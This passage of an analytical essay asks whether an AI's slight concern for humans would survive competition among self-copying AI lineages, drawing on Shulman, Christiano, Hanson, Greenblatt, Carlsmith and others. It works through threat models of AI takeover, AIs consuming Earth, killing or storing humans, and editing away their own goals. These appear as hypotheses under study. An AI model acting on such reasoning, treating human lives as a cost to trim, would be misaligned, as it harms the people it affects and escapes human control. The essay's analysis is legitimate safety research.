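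Until then, their goals would slow them down only because each probe has to carry instructions about what to do at the end. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that. Data storage would be a small part of a probe that also carries engines, factory equipment and shielding, so the probe might travel only a trillionth slower. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light.

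Shulman argues that cosmic expansion puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race would end before the Locusts could surround the Eudaimonians and take everything beyond them. In an endless universe full of unclaimed galaxies, even this gap would eventually let the Locusts get far enough ahead to do so.

His numbers can be checked with some geometry. If the civilizations start 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians are up to 10 light-years closer to some galaxies. The Locusts gain a trillionth of the distance traveled, so they would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to make up that difference and surround their rivals. The reachable universe extends only 16.5 billion light-years, about a 600th of that distance. The Eudaimonians would end up with 49.9% of it.

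Rival AIs from Earth would start much closer together, which weakens this part of the argument. If two lineages launched from bases eight light-minutes apart, the distance from Earth to the Sun, the one with faster probes would make up the gap after only 16 million light-years. If every probe kept exactly to schedule, that lineage would be first to reach almost every galaxy in the reachable universe, though never by more than about six days.

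For AIs from the same solar system, then, the argument depends more on luck than on cosmic expansion. Shulman made the same point, arguing that meteorite impacts, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would matter far more than a one-trillionth difference in speed. If luck typically shifted each arrival by a year or so, the slower probes would still get there first about 49.7% of the time. Launching a week earlier would more than make up for being a trillionth slower over the whole journey.

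Shulman was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's idea of burning the cosmic commons, in which colonists waste most of what they find to travel slightly faster. He said the Eudaimonians could copy this waste wherever it made them usefully faster, and would stop once few unclaimed galaxies were left, since they would have no reason to burn the last ones. Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who held a large part of the frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He also expected digital error correction to keep the instructions intact.

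A residual concern for humans would need even less storage than the Eudaimonians' goals. Humans all live in one solar system, so a probe bound for another galaxy might carry no instructions about them, or only an order to leave that system alone.

### Competing first and spending later

In *Why might the future be good* (2013), Christiano argues more generally that selection favors patience, and that it has only seemed to favor selfishness because of two limitations of living things. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they had to evolve direct urges to eat, fight and reproduce. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, so even a far-sighted parent has little lasting influence.

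Machines might have neither limitation. An AI that wants anything at all from the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself now. Christiano argued that if all the competitors reasoned this way, selection would favor those that cared most about the long run, whatever else they valued, much as patient investors end up with more of the wealth.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that AIs with stable, far-sighted goals might be less efficient than AIs built in other ways, and might lose to them. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. This exception is a large one if the AIs are fighting over a single planet.

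Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, named the idea after an argument in game theory. In some games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works only when an extra move never hurts. Christiano's real-world assumption is that whatever an AI with other goals does to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if the group can decide later what to use it for.

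He was writing about humans who have AIs that obey them. If the humans control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%, the humans can split into 99 groups that each compete as well as the AI does, and together they should expect to keep their 99%. The same reasoning applies to a population of AIs in which lineages with a small concern for humans hold 90% of the resources. If those lineages can do everything their ruthless rivals do, they keep their 90% and the selection coefficient is zero.

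In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained the idea by imagining a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both do the same things until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the AI makes paperclips.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point, but he lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that some competitors spend part of their resources on the present. If the humans in his example put only a tenth of their 99% into gaining future influence while the AI used everything it had, the AI would end up with about 9% instead of 1%. The effect is much smaller for AIs with a residual concern. If two lineages start out equal and one spends a billionth of its resources on humans before they compete, its final share is a quarter of a billionth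 below one half.

An AI that spends later must also hold on to what it has gathered. That is easier if defense beats attack in space, so that a small force can protect a star system from a larger one. People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that defense has this advantage, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the probability at about 80%.

### Caring mostly about long-run power

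Greenblatt gave a short version of the argument in a 2024 reply to Eli Tyre, who had argued that competition would wear away tiny amounts of caring unless AIs learned to coordinate first. Greenblatt said that any AI that mostly cares about long-run power can do whatever is needed to secure it. Such an AI should be competitive with any other, so selection would not remove it for also caring slightly about humans.

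One commenter objected that evolution had produced Greenblatt, who presumably does not care mostly about power. Greenblatt clarified that he claimed only that selection wouldn't eliminate such agents, and had no strong view about which others would persist. The commenter then argued that agents planning for the long run often lose, because they have to survive the short run first. Greenblatt answered that an AI that could follow this argument would also take care of its short-term survival, as a means to its long-term goals. He added that it will be much easier for AIs to keep their values stable than it was for people in the past.

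Tyre's own reply is harder to answer. He pointed out that an AI can do well in competition because it plans patiently or because it happens to want things that help it win. He expects early AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, so selection at that stage would act more on what they want. Later AIs would plan well enough for their values to matter less to whether they win. On this view, whether a slight concern survives depends on how many generations pass before AIs become patient planners.

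Tyre did not estimate how strong the early selection would be. A short-sighted AI that used a billionth of its resources on humans would lose only about a billionth of its growth, but it might carelessly use much more. If the concern reduced growth by 1% per generation and started in half of the lineages, it would be in 27% of them after a hundred generations. Early selection could therefore make the concern much less common, but only if the concern slowed growth far more than Christiano has in mind or the early period lasted a very long time.

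Coordination could also be worse for humans than competition. Another participant in the discussion suggested that without coordination, some AIs might keep small leftover values because neither selection nor deliberate intervention had removed them.

### Why protection for humans cannot wait

The weakest step in these arguments is the assumption that spending can be postponed. The Eudaimonians lose little by waiting, because the people they want to create don't exist yet. But an AI's small concern for humans is for people who are already alive, and they may all be dead by the end of the competition if the AI ignores them until then.

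This is a problem for Greenblatt's argument. Selection can't act on a concern that never changes what an AI does while it is competing, but such a concern also doesn't protect anyone during the competition. Christiano's argument about patience has the same problem. He expects selection to favor preferences about the distant future over those about the near future, and wanting eight billion particular people to survive the next decade is partly a preference about the near future.

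Protecting humans early would therefore put a lineage at some disadvantage, but the concern could survive even a fairly large disadvantage if the dangerous period were short. Suppose protecting humans slows a lineage's growth by 1% in each of the first ten generations and by nothing afterwards. If half the lineages have the concern at the start, about 47.5% still have it at the end. Even if protecting humans halved those lineages' resources once, AIs with the concern would still hold a third of all resources.

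Humans could die out even if an AI's small concern for them survived. Greenblatt acknowledges that in an all-out race on Earth, keeping people alive might take vastly more resources, and might exceed the millionth or billionth of its resources that an AI with so little concern would give. He is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before things got that bad. If they didn't, an AI willing to give at most a billionth of its resources would let people die once keeping them alive took more than that.

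Threats could have the same result. Christiano lists human fragility among the ways strategy stealing could fail, because an AI that doesn't need humans could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Carlsmith also counts having to protect frail biological humans as a weakness that rivals may not share. This could seriously handicap an AI that cared a great deal about people. An AI with only a slight concern would refuse any ransom larger than a billionth of its resources, so threats couldn't slow its growth by much, but the rival might carry them out.

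An AI could postpone most of the resource use by storing people and reviving them later. Christiano mentions this as an extreme option that he thinks would work, though he says most people would be very unhappy with a world where it became necessary. He told Soares that the difference between being stored and staying alive matters for an AI that cares a trillionth, but that he doesn't think humans would have to die at all if it cares a billionth. To store people, the AI would have to freeze or scan everyone before its industry, or a rival's, made Earth unlivable.

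## The case that competition would wear the concern away

Freezing or scanning everyone would save them only if some AI still wanted to revive them later. Critics of Christiano's view doubt that any would. In September 2024, contributors to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, discussed his dispute with Soares in a thread called *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* Tyre argued there that competition would wear away an AI's concern for humans, and Greenblatt replied to that argument.

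Tyre claims that natural selection always operates by default. Humans pursue their own goals, and few men try to father hundreds of children by donating sperm, but those who do leave more descendants. Unless people agree to intervene, he expects the traits that leave the most descendants to become dominant eventually. He expects the same of AIs that build other AIs. Some would care a bit more about humans than others, some would be more careful about creating successors, and the ones best at seizing resources would spread. After many generations, the AIs would have whatever values were fittest in the early years, and those values would shape the universe from then on.

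On this account, humans benefit from a slight concern only if some early AIs have it and AIs learn to coordinate before selection has gone far. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate, so he thinks the outcome depends on how many generations pass before they do. He makes exceptions for patient AIs that postpone everything except gathering resources, and for a single AI that gets too far ahead to have rivals.

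Tyre also thought that tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to disappear. The odds formula implies the opposite if the disadvantage is proportional to the concern, since selection takes longer to remove a trait with a smaller disadvantage. The sperm donors in his example have about a hundred times as many children as other men, an advantage far larger than a billionth. But a tiny concern might be fragile because an AI that would give humans at most a billionth of its resources would presumably devote no more than that to making sure its successors cared about humans too, and would protect its main goals much more carefully.

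The argument also works only if AIs keep building new AIs. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs capable of improving themselves would probably fear more capable systems and hold back from doing so. Much depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning the improved versions. If they could recognize the risk before they could align the improved versions, there might be few generations for selection to work on. But Tyre had already listed caution about making successors among the traits that would vary. Because an AI that makes no successors has no descendants, selection would favor less cautious AIs far more strongly than it would favor dropping a concern worth a billionth.

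### Cutting waste

AIs might remove the concern themselves before selection did. One participant in the thread expected AIs to spend most of their resources competing with each other and to edit wasteful spending out of their own goals. If so, the size of the selection coefficient would hardly matter, because an AI could delete in one step a concern that selection might take a billion generations to remove.

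An AI would judge such an edit by the goals it has now, though. Suppose it would use as much as a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and doing so takes only a trillionth. Deleting the concern would save that trillionth but lose something the AI values a thousand times as much. The edit would make sense if the AI sees the concern as a defect rather than one of its goals, or if the AI might need that trillionth to survive. Otherwise, it would want to keep the concern for the same reason it wants to keep its other goals.

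ryan b, who also answered in the thread, thinks the main expense would be computation. An AI that cared about humans would have to keep thinking about them, and the better humanity did, the more thinking that would take. The share of its computing power would be highest at the beginning, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. Above all, humans would make other problems harder. A single pendulum is easy to predict and a double pendulum is not. In the same way, an AI that had to allow for people would lose mathematical shortcuts, such as symmetries and terms it could otherwise set to zero, at every level from long-range planning down to the design of its hardware. ryan b even suggests that working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity would probably cost more than the sunlight is worth.

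An AI that spent a year on the question, using as much power as all of humanity uses today, would consume about as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in an hour.

Concern for humans would be a far more serious disadvantage if it added work to every computation, because it could then slow an AI's growth by much more than a billionth. But the AI would lose shortcuts only in problems where humans make a difference. It could treat Earth as a region to stay out of, which would add a condition to its plans for the Solar System but wouldn't affect the design of a factory in another galaxy. AIs with no concern for humans would also have to model humans for as long as humans could interfere.

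The burden would therefore be heaviest on Earth in the first years, as ryan b says, and an impatient AI would mind that most. Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less likely to take over, partly because it would care less about doing so.

### Hanson's frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built a mathematical model of what competition does to colonists who spread through space. He pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis and then launches seeds, which are probes that can start new colonies elsewhere. Let R be the resources the colony has when it launches, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. If the oases ahead are empty, the expected number of new colonies is

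G = R / (C × A)

Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whichever seed lands first gets the oasis. If each colony at the frontier founded two others on average, a lineage could launch its seeds earlier, when its colonies had only half the resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Other lineages could then overtake them in the same way, until nobody could go any faster without dying out. At that speed G is exactly 1, so if each colony launches a million seeds, on average 999,999 are lost.

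A lineage moving at this speed has no spare resources. If it diverts a share c of them to anything other than expansion, G falls to 1 − c. It can then either keep up with the frontier and shrink by that fraction with every hop, which makes its selection coefficient c, or stay longer at each oasis to grow the missing resources and fall behind. The effect is the same whether the diverted resources go to art, comfort or keeping humans alive, because all of them could have gone into more seeds or sturdier ones. Hanson calculates that when the danger per light-year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as good at penetrating obstacles are worth a trillion plain ones.

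This argument applies to a concern of any size, unlike most arguments for erosion. On an endless frontier, even a lineage that diverted only a trillionth of its resources would eventually disappear from the leading edge.

The same equations can be used to calculate how far the frontier would have to travel first. If a colony's resources are growing at a rate g when it launches, it needs an extra time of c/g to replace the share c it gave away. The lineage therefore loses a fraction c/(gT) of its speed, where T is the time between one landing and the next. With constant danger per light-year, Hanson's condition for the best launch time makes gT at least as large as the natural logarithm of A, which is about 14 if one seed in a million survives. A lineage that diverted a billionth of its resources at every oasis would be slower by at most 7 parts in 100 billion. By the edge of the reachable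 universe, 16.5 billion light-years away, it would be at most 1.2 light-years behind a lineage that diverted nothing. That is less than the usual distance between neighboring stars, so luck in finding the next oasis would often matter more. Diverting 1% could leave a lineage 12 million light-years behind.

These figures assume that the lineage pays at every oasis, and not only near the Sun.

Hanson's model also needs colonists with varied values, colonies free to act on them, and enough hops for selection to favor some values over others. He assumes that technology has stopped improving. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he added the assumption that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan violates this assumption by sending probes from the Sun straight to other galaxies. If that worked, most galaxies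 would be one hop from home, and there would be little of the long race that produces Hanson's result. Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

Hanson also suggests in the 2008 chapter that colonists could occasionally divert a tiny fraction of resources at oases far behind the leading edge and still be competitive for a long time. They might, for example, leave a few members to settle permanently. He says selection acts against this "only weakly". Attacking a developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, so the settlers could hold it indefinitely, and whatever they valued would shape the region long after the frontier had moved on.

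Earth is as far behind the frontier as anywhere can be. If Hanson is right about the regions left behind, people's survival depends mostly on the AIs that stay in the Solar System and little on the race in distant galaxies. But those AIs would first have to leave Earth alone while they prepared to expand. In Hanson's model, colonists facing constant danger in flight don't launch until growth at home begins to slow. This suggests that the fastest colonists would use up the Solar System's most convenient resources before they left.

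### Selfish AIs and a crowded Solar System

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that selection would favor selfish AIs well before anyone colonized space. By selfish he meant behavior that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whatever the AI's intentions. He thought competition between companies and between militaries could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that selection usually produces selfish behavior. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so businesses using the second kind would tend to win. He compared this selfishness to that of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them.

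Killing cubs gives a male lion many more offspring, and an AI that breaks the law might make a company much more money. Both advantages are far larger than a billionth. Hendrycks was also writing mainly about AIs that people still choose between, so his argument applies more to which AIs gain power than to what happens to a small concern for humans afterwards.

To show that selection doesn't depend on biology, he pointed to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any inherited trait changes. If successors copy the trait perfectly, the equation reads

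change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a lineage's value for the trait, w is its number of successors and w̄ is the average number. For a concern that half the lineages have and that reduces growth by a billionth, the right-hand side is about minus a quarter of a billionth per generation. The equation does apply to AIs, as Hendrycks said, but it also shows how little selection does when the trait barely affects growth.

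His answer to the problem of slowness was that AIs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. Over a billion generations, even a disadvantage of a billionth per generation would matter. But an AI also has less time to grow in a shorter generation. If its resources double every year and it makes a successor every three seconds, it grows by less than one part in ten million per generation, and a concern that takes a billionth of its income reduces that growth by only a billionth. The effect over a year is about the same as with one generation a year, unless AIs also displace each other every few seconds.

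Since then, other writers have extended the argument to periods when growth has stopped. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they usually won fights over territory. Assadi suggests that AIs' goals could disappear once they stopped being useful, as whales' feet did. But legs that drag in the water slow a swimming animal by far more than a billionth, so whales are a poor guide to how quickly selection would remove a concern that small.

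Assadi's argument about time is harder to dismiss. He argues that technology has been changing too fast for selection to take full effect, so selection need not be weak just because many modern customs and institutions seem to survive despite being a competitive disadvantage. What helps a country with steam engines may be useless to one with computers. If technology eventually stops improving, the same traits could stay advantageous indefinitely, and selection would have much longer to act on small differences.

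Raemon (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, describes how competition could kill humans even if early AIs were fairly kind. In this scenario, the AIs first agree to protect Earth and leave it some sunlight. But digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and once a single lineage wants to grab as much as possible, such lineages start to spread. While the Solar System still has unclaimed matter, every lineage can grow without touching Earth. Once that matter is gone and other AIs have claimed or are contesting the nearby stars, only Earth is left to take. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, but is very uncertain about the whole scenario.

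Earth would be worth much more to AIs in this position than its share of the sunlight suggests. It contains about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets, and about half the rock in the four inner ones. A lineage that owned a thousandth of the planets' mass could roughly triple its holdings by taking Earth. An AI with only a slight concern for humans would not give up that chance for their sake. Earth's protection would then depend on an agreement the AIs could enforce. Raemon accepts that they might well reach one, but thinks it could come too late, because generations of evolution might, within a year, produce AIs that no longer cared about anything worth protecting.

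It's less clear that extra rock would be valuable. Half of Mercury's mass is enough to collect all the Sun's light, so matter beyond that would bring AIs no more sunlight. They could still use it for computers or as fuel, but growth might slow well before anyone needed to break up Earth.

### Locusts

Carlsmith's 2025 talk includes an argument that doesn't depend on a shortage of matter. Suppose some competitors have values like those of Shulman's Locusts, and burning an entire galaxy would let colonists reach the next one 1% faster. AIs that wanted to build something in that galaxy, even paperclips, would be reluctant to burn it, but Locusts wouldn't hesitate, since they have no other plans for it.

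Other AIs could copy the locusts, but then they would have to burn most of what they wanted to keep. They could not avoid this by making a deal with the locusts. Two AIs with ordinary goals could both benefit from agreeing not to burn galaxies, much as countries can agree to limit their weapons. But locusts want to consume resources, so they would gain nothing from such an agreement and would be happy to continue an arms race.

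Carlsmith thinks selection would push other AIs in the same direction, since any AI that came to value growth for its own sake would have a slight advantage over those that wanted resources for something else. He concludes the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to enforce them.

Over 16.5 billion light-years, a 1% gain in speed would put the locusts up to 165 million light-years ahead. But concern for humans accounts for almost none of the difference. An AI that wanted to fill galaxies with paperclips would lose to the locusts because of that goal, and its disadvantage would be nearly the same whether or not it also cared about people. Its slight concern for humans would disappear along with everything else it valued.

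We can also imagine locusts with a slight concern for humans, which would burn every star in the Milky Way except the Sun. The Sun supplies only about one part in 100 billion of the galaxy's power, so selection would barely favor locusts that burned everything. The outcome for humans would then depend on whether the AIs that become locusts happen to have the concern at the start and keep it as their other goals change.

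Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics of space travel, and the gain from burning a galaxy could be small. Colonists already moving at 99% of the speed of light could speed up by at most about 1%, however much they burned, because nothing can travel faster than light.

Greenblatt, the commenter who put the chance of a defensive advantage in space at about 80%, thinks locusts probably wouldn't take much. He expects that whoever reaches some resources first can defend them easily, because attackers have to send their forces over huge distances while defenders can use a small fraction of what is already there. He thinks letting locusts compete freely might lose about 20% of the value of the future. Hanson had made a similar assumption about settled oases. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage, world government and close coordination as three conditions that could each stop competition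 from deciding the future.

If Greenblatt is right, AIs that hold the Solar System could protect it without growing as fast as their rivals, and a slight concern for humans wouldn't put their territory at risk. A defensive advantage would help less in a race to unclaimed galaxies, where locusts could still arrive first.

Greenblatt also gave reasons why defense might fail. The most efficient large structures in space may be too slow to dodge an attack, so a safer design would waste resources. Attackers might also be able to destroy whole regions, for instance by making stars explode or by triggering vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. Based on what the best-informed people have told him, he thinks it is about 40% likely that some civilization could cause vacuum decay. His 80% estimate doesn't cover such attacks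 because they capture nothing.

Earth would be among the easiest targets because it can't move out of the way and anyone can calculate its position far in advance, so a defender would have to stop every incoming object. An AI with only slight concern for humans would probably provide that defense only if it already needed the same defenses for its own property nearby.

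## Whether a slight concern spends a fixed share, a fixed amount or nothing

Whether an AI would use extra resources to defend Earth depends on what its slight concern consists of. So far, a slight concern has meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, such as a billionth. But an AI could also value humans by a small amount that doesn't grow with its wealth, or prefer that they live but never act on that preference. Humans would fare very differently in each case, and so would the concern, because selection acts only on what a lineage spends.

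### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky, of MIRI, compares an AI that could spare Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. Earth receives 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77.18 just because he is rich. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

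Yudkowsky makes clear that his comparison with Arnault only answers people who think superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large, even if they don't care about humans at all. He accepts that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and that an AI would have a reason to leave a gap in its Dyson swarm if it were fond of something that lives on Earth. The comparison therefore doesn't apply to an AI that wants humans to live, even if only a little.

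He also asks why the Solar System would need to be large if developers could make an AI care about humanity, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body running. It wouldn't need to be large if the AI cared a great deal, but size matters a lot if the AI would give up only a billionth of what it has. A billionth of the Sun's output is far more than 800 gigawatts, while a billionth of the power humanity uses today is far less.

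In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares set a stricter test. They argue that even an AI that could easily spare 800 gigawatts would leave it to humans only if it preferred that to every other use of the power. Most people, for example, could easily afford enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, but they don't buy it.

### One galaxy is still a galaxy

A commenter raised a similar objection in 2025 under Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. Greenblatt had argued that very small amounts of motivation could be enough to save most people from the AIs' industrial expansion. The commenter thought it was a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly would spend a slight share of its resources. Suppose the AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve Earth. That is a tiny share, but the galaxy has perhaps a hundred billion stars, and the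 AI could do a great deal with them.

The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They would buy apples only if they got tired of peaches or liked variety for its own sake, and the commenter thought Greenblatt was implicitly assuming that AIs had such a preference.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant that an AI would actually "pay small costs at the margin" when it made decisions, up to somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He called the commenter's example a slight preference instead. He agreed that an AI might prefer a universe with humans in it and still not give up a galaxy for them, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would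 have no reason to keep the humans who were there at the start. But people often care about more than that, he said, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy.

The commenter was not persuaded, because caring in proportion to one's wealth seemed to describe some human behavior well but to be a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Another participant thought that a mind that ignored absolute quantities in this way would be worse at many other tasks, so training should remove the habit.

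Another comment in the discussion shows how much the choice of measure matters. An 80-kilogram person might need 8 tonnes of matter, a hundred times their own mass, to live in minimal comfort. The commenter estimated that 8 tonnes of the best possible computer could perform 10^39 operations in a second, which would take all of today's computers about 3 billion years, and concluded that misaligned AIs wouldn't keep people in their bodies. But 8 tonnes for each of eight billion people is about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass, so an AI willing to give up a billionth of what it owns could provide that much even if it owned only Earth.

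### What makes an AI pay by share

A short calculation makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose an AI has resources R, which are worth v(R) to its other goals. Sparing humans takes an amount c, and their survival is worth b to it. The AI spares them if the loss to its other goals is smaller than b:

v(R) − v(R − c) < b

If every extra galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the last, v(R) can be R. The left-hand side is then c, and the most the AI will give up is a fixed amount, however much it has. If instead every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, v(R) is ln R. The left-hand side is then very close to c/R, and the most it will give up is a fixed share. If b is one billionth, it would give up a billionth of its resources, whether it has a planet, a galaxy or the reachable universe.

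So the commenter was right that Greenblatt's kind of caring needs something extra. Diminishing returns would be enough, but a rule against killing whoever is already there might be too, and that rule is closer to Greenblatt's example of the extra galaxy.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would ever run out of uses for energy, because if its goals had a hundred parts, at least one could probably always benefit from a little more. But an AI can spend a fixed share of its resources on humans without ever having enough. When v(R) is ln R, more resources are always better, but a given amount matters less to an AI that already has a lot. On another page of the book's supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Soares warn that an AI with fragments of human values is different from one with the full set at a low weight. The full set might guide more of what the AI did once its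 other wishes were mostly satisfied, but fragments might never add up to wanting people to flourish, however much the AI had to spare.

A reader on Redwood Research's site gave an example of an AI that would give up at most a fixed amount for humans. The AI loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills, gains 1,000 from a star it uses itself, and gains 10 from a star it gives to humans. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion units, which is more than the Solar System is worth to it but much less than the reachable universe is. The reader concluded that this AI would slow its expansion slightly to keep people alive and give them little else.

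With the reader's numbers, the AI would hardly delay its expansion for people's sake. It values everyone alive at eight billion units, as much as eight million stars. At Ord's rate of loss, three galaxies a year, each year of delay loses about 300 billion stars, so the AI would wait about 14 minutes. A month's delay would lose about three thousand times as much as it thinks everyone alive is worth. It would be willing to leave Earth its sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but people would first have to survive the expansion. The numbers were only an illustration, but any AI with a fixed limit on what it would give up for humans would also delay very little if its prospects were large enough.

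Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes listed two more ways for an AI to care slightly and still let people die. It might want to give a small share to each of a vast number of causes, so humanity would have to compete with all the others. Or it might decide what to do with each block of resources separately, and helping humans might always be an option but never quite the best one. The commenter thought it strange to be confident that AIs would care in Greenblatt's way instead. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care for their own reasons, and care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources keeping humans alive. At Ord's rate of loss, one ten-billionth covers a delay of more than half a year.

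### When the concern does nothing

The exchange was about what AIs would be willing to pay. To see how selection would act, we can put what they actually spend into the odds formula, taking s in each generation to be the share of resources the lineage gives up. (If the spending reduces only the lineage's income, s is somewhat smaller.)

When a lineage never acts on its concern, s is zero and humans are no safer. This happens, for example, if an AI would accept a delay of a few minutes to protect humans, but protecting them would delay it by a month.

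A concern can also come to nothing because the AI never acts on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that AIs would fail in the same way. The commenter with the peaches suggested how this could happen. If an AI chooses partly at random, favoring what it cares about more, it might occasionally choose Earth in a single decision. But a plan with many steps gives it many chances to switch to something it likes better. An AI with a 90% chance of continuing at each of a hundred steps would finish the plan about once in 38,000 attempts.

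An AI could even spend resources on its concern without protecting anyone. Another commenter pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet, and an AI might settle for an imitation of living humans that takes few resources. Selection would then still act weakly against the concern.

### A fixed share

If a lineage gives up the same share of its resources in every generation, s stays constant, and the odds fall by the fraction s each generation for as long as the competition lasts. If s is a billionth, the odds halve about every 690 million generations.

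An AI would have to be quite generous to spend a fixed share of its resources on humans alone. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, far more than people need to survive. A fixed share makes more sense for an AI that cares about every weak species it meets. The kindness to weaker agents that Christiano describes is roughly of this sort, and one participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes described it as respect for the preferences of existing intelligent agents. Such an AI would find more species to spare as it spread, so its spending would grow with its territory.

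The share could still be very small. Suppose one star in a million has a planet with a weak species, and sparing each planet means giving up the same fraction of its star's light as Earth receives of the Sun's. The AI would give up 4.5 × 10^−16 of its light on average, and its odds would halve in about 1.5 million billion generations. If it left each species the whole star, it would give up a millionth of its light, and its odds would halve in about 690,000 generations.

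### A fixed amount

An AI that cares about the humans who exist now has only one planet to protect. Greenblatt's billionth is the most the AI would give up, and Earth won't need more just because the AI gains more resources. If another commenter is right that an AI might also care about whales and chimpanzees, sparing Earth would take more, but the AI would still have only one planet to protect because those animals live here too.

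Call the amount that Earth takes in each generation c, and the lineage's resources R(t). In generation t it gives up the share

s(t) = c / R(t)

Suppose that the lineage's resources double every generation. The share then halves every generation, and for small shares the total fall in the odds is

c/R(0) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2c / R(0)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. If we start counting when the lineage has the whole output of the Sun, and c is the sunlight that lands on Earth, then c/R(0) is 4.5 × 10^−10 and the total loss is about 9 × 10^−10. Half of it comes in the first generation, three quarters in the first two, and 99.9% in the first ten.

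The table shows how far the odds fall in each case if the lineage that leaves Earth its sunlight grows until it owns at least one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which takes about 37 doublings.

| Generations | Concern never acted on | A billionth of resources every generation | Earth's sunlight, starting from the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10^−9 | 4.5 × 10^−10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10^−8 | 9 × 10^−10 |
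| 1 million | 0 | 0.1% | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 63% | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 10 billion | 0 | 99.995% | 9 × 10^−10 |

The result doesn't depend on resources doubling forever, which they can't do because nothing travels faster than light. A civilization that spreads at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. If its resources are 1, 8, 27 and so on times what it started with, the sum in brackets becomes 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which adds up to about 1.2. The total stays finite whenever resources grow as time raised to any power greater than one.

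Growth that stops early is more of a problem, because c/R then stops shrinking and the fixed amount becomes a fixed share. If a lineage held the Sun's whole output but never expanded beyond the Solar System, its odds would halve every 1.5 billion generations. If it held only a thousandth of that output and still left Earth all of its light, its odds would halve every 1.5 million generations. In the crowded Solar System that Raemon describes, selection against sparing Earth would therefore continue indefinitely, though slowly.

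Several lineages could share the burden, since Earth needs protecting only once. R(t) is then the combined resources of every lineage that contributes, and each loses less. But every lineage that cares about humans would do slightly better if another one contributed in its place. If they left the job to a single lineage, selection would act against that lineage alone, and the concern would use none of the others' resources.

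### When Earth takes half of what a lineage has

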